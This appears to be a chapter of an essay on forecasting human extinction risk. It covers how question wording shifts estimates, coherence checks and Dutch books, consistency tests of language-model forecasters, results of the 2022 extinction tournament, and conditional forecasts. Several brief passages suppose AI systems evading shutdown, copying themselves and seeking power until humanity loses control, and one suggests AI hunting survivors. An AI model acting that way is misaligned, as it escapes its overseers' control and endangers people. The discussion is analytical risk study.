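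Agreement is more informative when the forecasters' errors would be likely to have different causes. If engineers, historians and superforecasters each arrived at 3% through different reasoning, a single bad assumption would be less likely to explain their agreement than if they had all read the same report. But a prize for matching the other group gives each of them a reason to find out what the others think and move toward it. An organizer who wants to treat agreement as evidence should therefore collect each person's probability before announcing the prize.

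## How much the answer depends on how the question is asked

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific and asked them how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. The researchers then went back to the same people and showed them the odds of about ten other events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). This time, they asked people to give the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

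| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8.2 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 164 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 273. The hypothetical pause in AI development broke even at a risk of about 0.05%. The percentage answer is about 40 times that risk, while the odds answer is about 15,000 times lower than it. A government that consulted these people could get overwhelming support for either decision by choosing whether to ask for a percentage or for odds.

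### Why the answers moved so far

Most percentages that people meet in daily life are between 1% and 99%. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may say 2% because it is near the bottom of that range. The same person would give a much smaller number when shown a list of one-in-a-million events. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in which the researchers removed the rarest events from the list. Several people then chose the lowest remaining probability. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to convey that the risk was very low.

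Asking the question may also change how people think about the risk. The institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* notes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to consider it. Many respondents may have had no probability of extinction in mind until a researcher asked for one.

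Answers given as odds don't necessarily reflect people's beliefs better than answers given as percentages. The public's estimate of 1 in 15 million for all causes together is more than a thousand times lower than the 1 in 10,000 per century suggested by the lifespans of mammal species. Humans are probably harder to wipe out than most mammals, but people who have just read about lightning deaths are unlikely to have worked out how much harder.

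The experiment also changed both the format and the list of examples at once. To separate their effects, researchers could show some people rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others common events written as odds (1 in 6 for rolling a five). At the time of the interview, nobody at the institute had tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. Their estimates would probably change less, because many already had a considered view or were used to small numbers. But even if the AI experts' median of 3% fell by only a factor of a thousand, it would become about 1 in 33,000.

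Researchers can compare the accuracy of question formats by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger said that a project led by Pavel Atanasov was doing this, and that some formats had produced more accurate answers among the first few hundred people, though the result might not hold up. A format that helps people estimate bee-sting deaths might not help with extinction, where they have no vaguely remembered statistics to draw on.

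### Experts and small changes of wording

Wording affects even professional forecasters. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities because the invasion made the suspension easier to imagine, even though a suspension after an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

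The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which polled AI researchers, shows a similar pattern. One group's median estimate was 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. Failure of control is only one way for AI to cause this outcome, so the second number should not have been higher. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and a median can jump from 5% to 10% because respondents like round numbers. Still, a reader who saw only the second result would come away with an estimate twice as large as a reader who saw only the first.

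The same survey had a larger discrepancy about timing. The researchers' forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why they should take another 69 years.

### Turning inconsistent probabilities into a sure loss

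Comparisons like these, called coherence checks, test whether a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability, and a tester can apply them on the day of the forecast. The probabilities of extinction and survival by 2100 must add up to 100%. Extinction by 2100 can't be less likely than extinction by 2050, or more likely than a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100.

Some inconsistencies appear only when a tester compares several numbers together. Suppose Leo gives extinction by AI a 4% chance this century, extinction by anything else 3%, and extinction by any cause 5%. Each of the smaller numbers is compatible with the 5%, but they add up to 7%. If Leo treats his probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay $100, he will buy the first two tickets for $4 and $3 and sell the third for $5. He then loses $2 whatever happens, because any $100 he collects on the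 first two tickets he owes on the third.

| What happens | Leo's AI ticket | Leo's other-cause ticket | The ticket Leo sold | Leo's total, after paying $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | +$100 | $0 | −$100 | −$2 |
| Something else causes extinction | $0 | +$100 | −$100 | −$2 |
| Humans survive | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$2 |

Leo can't know which row he will end up in, but he loses $2 in all of them. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

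*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit an opponent could guarantee per dollar staked. Leo's opponent makes 2 cents by staking a dollar on each of three tickets that pay a dollar, so Leo's incoherence is two thirds of a cent. This is also the smallest correction that would make him coherent. If he moves each number by two thirds of a percentage point, to 3.33%, 2.33% and 5.67%, the first two add up to the third, allowing for rounding.

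Measures based on betting losses can make inconsistencies about rare events look trivial. Someone who put the probability of extinction by AI at 2% in one answer and 1 in 30 million in another would lose only one cent per dollar staked, even though the first probability is 600,000 times the second. A test of extinction forecasts therefore has to consider the ratio between the answers as well.

### Metaculus on extinction and on collapse

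At one point, the Metaculus forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 0.3%. The site's Ragnarök series, a set of questions about global catastrophes, implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% by the same year. Some readers thought the two forecasts contradicted each other.

The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because a 95% fall from today's population would leave about 410 million people alive. They would be incoherent only if they made extinction likelier than such a collapse. Together, they imply that only about 2.5% of these collapses would end in extinction. That figure reflects an opinion about how well survivors would cope, which a reader may find too optimistic. A later calculation put the probability of extinction at 0.5% and of collapse at 3.5%, which implies that one collapse in seven would kill everyone.

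In the collapse series, Metaculus combined its users' forecasts in two ways that gave inconsistent results. The first implied a probability of 12.16%, and the second, which gave more weight to people with better records, implied 3.66%. Both numbers were for the same event by the same date, so they can't both be right. Anyone who accepted both as prices for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens would buy one ticket for about 12 cents, sell an identical one for about 4, and lose the difference.

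Each individual forecaster may still have been consistent. Different people may answer different questions on a site, and even when everybody answers all of them, the medians can be incoherent though each person is consistent. For example, three forecasters might think that only AI or a pandemic could cause extinction. The first gives AI 9% and a pandemic 1%, for a total of 10%. The second gives AI 1% and a pandemic 9%, also for a total of 10%. The third gives 1% to each, for a total of 2%. The medians are 1% for AI, 1% for a pandemic and 10% for extinction by either. A tester needs the forecasters' individual answers to find out whether they contradict themselves.

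### Tests on language models

These checks are easier to run on language models than on people, because a researcher can put each question to a model in a new chat, where it has no record of its earlier answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten rules to up to 5,000 sets of related questions for each forecaster. They counted a set as a failure if the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%. On questions from prediction sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the tests that paired an event with its negation and 56% of the tests that reworded the same question.

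Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy on questions that had already resolved. A correlation of 1 would mean the two went together perfectly.

| Rule | Correlation with Brier score, prediction-site questions | Correlation with Brier score, questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
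| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency with the rule for conditional probabilities was the best guide to a model's forecasting accuracy. Consistency and accuracy are linked partly because stronger models tend to be better at everything. When the researchers adjusted a model's answers to satisfy one rule, the model broke that rule less often but didn't reliably become more accurate. The accuracy scores may also be off. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that questions written from news articles after the event often contain clues to the answer.

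Training a model to forecast can also make its forecasts more coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that such training cut a small model's inconsistencies by 15% on questions that resolve as late as 2028, as measured by the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting them. But the model got worse at giving an event and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%.

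The 2026 results are better in some ways. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about the next day's return on various stocks. Each model answered 14 logically connected questions in separate sessions. The profit guaranteed by betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but they ranked the models in a very similar order (rank correlation 0.91). Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their Brier scores but not the coherence test.

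Andrews and Sarkar then looked more closely at the most coherent of the 15, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks had a large effect on the model, much as the list of rare events did on the public. Its incoherence rose significantly when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%, and about tenfold after the worst remarks, such as when the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. When the model saw all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared.

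Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast when they tested three models on 30 sets of related questions about politics, technology and other world events. In separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of the sets and the smaller Gemma 4 in one of the 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one chat to the next.

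Human forecasters could produce the same result. Someone who enters probabilities for extinction, catastrophe and survival on one page can see that they have to be consistent and can adjust them to fit, even if all of them are guesses. A stricter test would be to ask the questions weeks apart and in different formats, then compare the answers.

### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster can pass every coherence check and still be hopelessly inaccurate. Both of these people obey all the rules:

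| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.001% | 40% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.002% | 70% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.1% | 90% |
| Survival past 2100 | 99.998% | 30% |

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, argues that it is hard for forecasts to be consistent but wrong, because each one must look defensible on its own while all of them err in a coordinated way. The company concedes that an agent that answers 50% to everything can be consistent and useless, so the argument works only if the individual forecasts are already reasonable. Past results show roughly what is reasonable for elections and stock prices, but optimists and pessimists disagree about what is reasonable for extinction. A single mistaken assumption could also make all of a forecaster's extinction estimates wrong while keeping them consistent with each other.

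Probabilities can be well calibrated without being coherent. Matta, Naphade and Zou found in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that common ways of estimating a language model's confidence look well calibrated but systematically break the rules of probability.

If a set of probabilities is incoherent, at least one of them must be wrong, and we can calculate the smallest that the largest error could be. True probabilities obey the rules of probability, so at least one of Leo's three numbers is off by two thirds of a percentage point or more. The public's two medians for extinction by AI differ by a factor of 600,000. If the true probability is their geometric mean, both are off by a factor of about 775, and if it is anything else, one of them is off by more.

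## What the largest extinction forecasting tournament found

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The median probability of extinction by AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The organizers paid 169 people to argue with one another, hoping that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgment would bring the two groups closer.

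The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as Williams, writing with the institute, reports. Hadshar, who wrote about the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers, but Hadshar's own table includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters. The tournament's full report lists 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate.

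### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organizers mixed superforecasters and experts on the same teams, and in the last stage each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants had to explain their forecasts throughout, and they wrote more than five million words.

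Every participant forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100 and answered a random selection of shorter-range questions. The tournament counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe.

Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the institute paid the winners. For questions that would resolve soon, it set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For longer-term questions, it used reciprocal scoring, which let participants earn money by predicting what superforecasters and experts would say.

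As in shadowing, participants also gave their own probabilities of extinction, with no payment attached. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute's report mainly uses these probabilities.

### The forecasts for 2100

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The table also gives the forecasts for particular causes, where the experts are specialists in the relevant field.

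| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction by natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.0043% | about 1 |

The two groups agreed almost exactly about the risk of extinction from natural causes. Karger took this as a sign that experts don't exaggerate every small risk. The agreement is fairly weak evidence for that, because both groups could look up the same published asteroid estimates, and nobody has comparable data on AI.

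The superforecasters thought AI less likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe (2.13% against 4%), but five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how often they expected a catastrophe to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. This was about 1 in 54 for nuclear catastrophes and about 1 in 6 for AI catastrophes. The AI experts' figure for AI catastrophes was similar, at 1 in 4. The two groups' disagreement about extinction by AI was therefore mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

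Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI ranked so high for extinction because people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, but an AI could hunt them down. According to Hadshar, some participants argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to spend the large amount of resources needed to kill them. Others answered that an AI might need to succeed only once.

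Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, tended to give lower probabilities themselves. Among the top fifth by this score, the median probability of extinction by AI was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the 5 AI experts. If a high reciprocal score is a sign of good judgment, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers.

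But there are other explanations. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another. The scoring may also favor low estimates. Suppose that two forecasters each assume others share their estimate, and that the penalty is the squared distance from a median of 0.38%. A forecaster whose estimate is 0.088% misses by about 0.3 percentage points, while one whose estimate is 10% misses by 9.6, for a penalty roughly a thousand times larger. The second forecaster looks much worse at predicting other people's estimates, even though both made the same mistake.

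### Four months of argument

Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters' median also fell. Karger put little weight on the change because news during those months could have caused it and the usual test of statistical significance requires independent forecasts.

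Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views. They found this hard to explain if participants were carefully weighing evidence. It was easier to explain if people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would show they were wrong. In support, they reported that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future and overestimated how worried others were.

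The first of those findings has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s will make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain that way, and suggests that some participants hadn't understood what the other side thought.

The format can't have helped. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants complained that replies often took more than a week, and one said they had forgotten the argument by then. They also complained that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, found some excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one exchange, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, and a superforecaster replied that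 one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organizers had spread the discussion over too many questions. In his account, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why they might be wrong. One teammate's view did shift after he pointed them to existing work on how a machine could reason about causes.

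The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group estimated the risk at 20% and the skeptics estimated it at 0.12%, and longer, better-structured discussion again produced little agreement.

### Who took part and who left

The experts were volunteers, and nobody knows how well they represent their fields. About 500 people applied, and analysts chose among them by publications and work history. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and it has long taken AI risk seriously. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, but met only a small fraction of the participants.

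Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts did not take part because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they declined because they thought the experts were wrong. If both kinds of absence were common, the experts who took part were less worried than their colleagues, and the superforecasters who took part were more worried than other superforecasters. Karger therefore warned against assuming that the right answer lies between the two medians.

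According to a comment on the announcement, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. This left very few people in some fields. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* includes answers from 14 biorisk experts before the tournament and 7 after it. Karger accepted that the dropouts were a big problem for measuring persuasion, because nobody can observe whether the people who left would have changed their minds. He was less worried about the medians, since the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts.

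### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved, on subjects including nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

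The typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This is a reason not to judge extinction forecasts by a short track record, because a rule that always predicts no change would be right every year until extinction happened.

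The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend.

The two groups differed most clearly on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

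| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The results surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. How strongly they favor the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the results would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But language models improved at many things at once, so a forecaster who missed the general trend would have missed all four. If the results amount to a single surprise, they favor the experts by a factor of only two to four.

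The experts expected more than the superforecasters did from both AI and climate technology, but they were right only about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

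### What a correlation near zero can show

The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would indicate whose long-range forecasts to trust. If the most accurate participants had mostly given extinction a low probability, for example, that would have been a reason to prefer low estimates.

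In this tournament, superforecasters weren't more accurate than the experts, and the more accurate participants weren't noticeably less worried about extinction than the others. This counts against the common argument that the superforecasters' 0.38% is preferable to the experts' 3% because superforecasters have the better record.

The data can't show that accuracy and views on extinction are unrelated. With *n* participants, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 1/√(*n* − 3). For all 169 participants that is 0.08, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. For the 30 or so AI experts, it would have to exceed about 0.36.

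With so few questions, each person's accuracy score also depends heavily on luck, which makes any real relationship look weaker. Suppose that luck accounts for 70% of the variation in the scores, and that the true correlation between skill and worry about AI is 0.25. The expected correlation in the data is then

0.25 × √0.3 = 0.14

and the analysis would probably miss it. The 38 questions also mixed hydrogen and nuclear weapons with AI, so someone who foresaw the progress in AI could have lost their advantage on the other subjects.

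Before the questions resolved, the institute compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found that their short-range forecasts barely differed. If two people give the same forecasts for 2024, we can't use the events of 2024 to tell which of them is right about 2100, even with a larger sample. Karger had predicted for this reason that the results would be muddled. He compared the problem to watching the start of a line that might stay flat or turn out to be exponential.

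### AI progress since the tournament

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic.

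| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
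| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist was less accurate than the table shows.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize for each. Their median answer was about 2054. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. Todd estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI-generated proof concerning one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem,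 in September 2026, about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

These misses probably have a common cause. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would continue, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so almost every forecast of what AI could do was too low. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on total output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

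### Whether faster AI means a higher risk of extinction

An estimate of the risk of extinction from AI depends partly on when the forecaster expects AI to become powerful enough to cause it. The tournament chose the philosopher Nick Bostrom to judge whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm by 2030 that it does, and the AI experts gave a 9% chance. Anyone whose low estimate of extinction rested on slow AI progress now has reason to raise it.

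In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares their answers with the same people's earlier forecasts of extinction by AI.

| Median for extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By AI, with no assumption about AGI | 2% | 0.225% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |

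The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled and the experts' tripled, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from nine times before. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a small part of the gap. Most participants already expected advanced AI this century, with median dates of 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. They mainly disagreed about what would happen after it arrived.

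The survey may understate the effect of early arrival, because it treated AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2069 as the same event. If AGI arrives in 2030, people have less time to learn how to control it, and it has 70 years instead of 31 to cause extinction before 2100. Astral Codex Ten doubted that forecasters who gave extinction by AI about 0.4% were reasoning this way. The institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them kept their forecasts. But AI progress since then has given them far more reason to be surprised.

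A less direct argument treats the misses as evidence about whose picture of AI is right. Suppose a superforecaster had 90% confidence in their own group's 0.38% and 10% in the experts' 3%, for an overall estimate of 0.64%. If they consider the recent results three times as likely on the experts' picture, their confidence in it rises to 25%, and their estimate becomes

0.75 × 0.38% + 0.25 × 3% = 1.0%

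This works only if people who are right about AI capabilities also tend to be right about extinction. The people who predict AI progress best might have no special insight into how governments would respond, or whether anyone could survive an attack by an AI. The near-zero correlations are no evidence that the two kinds of accuracy are related, though they are too imprecise to rule it out.

In at least one case, forecasters who were worried about a danger overestimated it. Researchers ran a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could matter for biological weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that the median virologist predicted results of 30% for novices with only the internet and 40% for those who also had a language model. Superforecasters predicted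 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual results, but they too overestimated how much the models would help.

AI can do better than expected on tests and still add less to a particular danger than experts fear. That trial measured what novices could do with the models of its time, so it provides little evidence about a future AI that acts on its own. A superforecaster who now expects AGI well before 2070, and still accepts the group's median answer for that case, should put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1% rather than 0.38%.

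## Conditional forecasts and earlier questions that do resolve

A forecaster can split a probability of extinction into a part that people will be able to check and a part that they won't. Suppose Nadia gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance. She gives a 20% chance to a warning sign before 2030, such as an AI system that copies itself to other computers and evades attempts to shut it down. If the sign appears, she thinks extinction will have a 30% chance. Her probability of extinction without the sign follows from these three numbers:

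(10% − 0.20 × 30%) / 0.80 = 5%

The 30% and the 5% are conditional forecasts, probabilities of one event assuming that another does or doesn't happen. The question about the sign is an intermediate question because it resolves soon and bears on the distant catastrophe. In 2030, a scorer can give Nadia's 20% a Brier score of 0.64 if the sign has appeared or 0.04 if it hasn't.

Nobody can score the 30% in this way. If the sign never appears, no one will find out what would have followed it. If it does appear, the 30% becomes an ordinary forecast of extinction, which nobody will be alive to score if it comes true. Omar also gives the sign a 20% chance, but he puts the chance of extinction at 0.3% if the sign appears and 0.05% if it doesn't, or 0.1% overall. His overall probability is one hundredth of Nadia's, but they will get identical scores in 2030 because they gave the sign the same chance.

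Writing down the conditional forecasts is still useful. If the sign appears and Nadia stays at 10%, anyone can point out that she said she would move to 30%.

### The value of information

Nadia can work out today how much the sign is likely to change her mind. She has a 20% chance of moving up by 20 percentage points and an 80% chance of moving down by 5, so her expected shift is

0.20 × 20 + 0.80 × 5 = 8 percentage points

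The upward and downward moves balance, so the average of her two possible future forecasts is still 10%.

Researchers call a measure of this kind the value of information. It describes how far a forecaster expects the answer to one question to move their forecast on another. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues based their measure on the logarithmic score instead of percentage points, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%. Before Nadia learns whether the sign appeared, she expects a logarithmic penalty of 0.325 on her forecast of extinction. She expects that learning this and updating would reduce the penalty to 0.281, so the sign's value of information is 0.044. A perfect question would reveal whether extinction happens and reduce the penalty to zero, so the sign's value is 13.6% of the maximum.

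The table compares this sign with two others that Nadia might have chosen. She gives extinction a 10% chance overall in each case.

| Sign | Chance that it appears | Extinction if it does | Extinction if it doesn't | Expected shift (points) | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original sign | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 | 13.6% |
| A dramatic but rare sign | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 1.6 | 5.5% |
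| A common but weak sign | 50% | 11% | 9% | 1 | 0.2% |

The dramatic sign would be terrifying, but Nadia is 99% sure she will never see it. A good intermediate question has to be both uncertain and closely connected to the catastrophe.

### Long chains of conditions

Some forecasters use many conditions instead of one. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the danger into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the six probabilities.

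| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
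| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's result was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The event whose probability he estimated is broader than extinction, since people could lose power permanently and survive.

A chain shows where two people disagree. A critic who accepts every probability except the third, which they put at 10%, gets 1.3% overall. People can also score forecasts for some of the steps. They could observe a trillion dollars of damage, for example, but not that a loss of power was permanent.

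The main objection to multiplying the probabilities of many steps is that the answer comes out too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that people estimate the later steps without imagining that the earlier ones have happened. If two steps depend entirely on the same unknown fact and each has a 50% chance, the chance of both is also 50%. Someone who forgets the connection multiplies the two probabilities and gets 25%.

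People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance, the whole chain has about a 90% chance, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 90% gets about 35%. And a chain describes only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's, for example, leaves out the possibility that people use an obedient AI to design a disease.

Small errors in each step of a long chain can greatly change the final estimate. If Carlsmith's first five probabilities were all ten percentage points too low, his final estimate should have been 12%. If they were all ten points too high, it should have been 1.8%. The objection is right that forecasters have particular reasons to err on the low side, but it doesn't prove that Carlsmith did. To judge the fifth step, for instance, he had to imagine a world that had suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI. Such a world might be more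 dangerous than ours, but its governments would also have had a clear warning.

The same method can produce a very high probability of extinction if someone starts from survival instead. Rosenberg and colleagues recorded both versions in a debate about AI. Skeptics argued that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and a worried participant replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose someone lists five things that must go wrong, gives each a 60% chance given the ones before it, and multiplies to get a 7.8% chance of extinction. If they do the same with five things that must go right, they get a 7.8% chance of survival, which implies a 92.2% chance of extinction. Anyone who uses a chain should therefore build one in each direction and compare the chances of extinction they imply.

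### Asking experts for better questions

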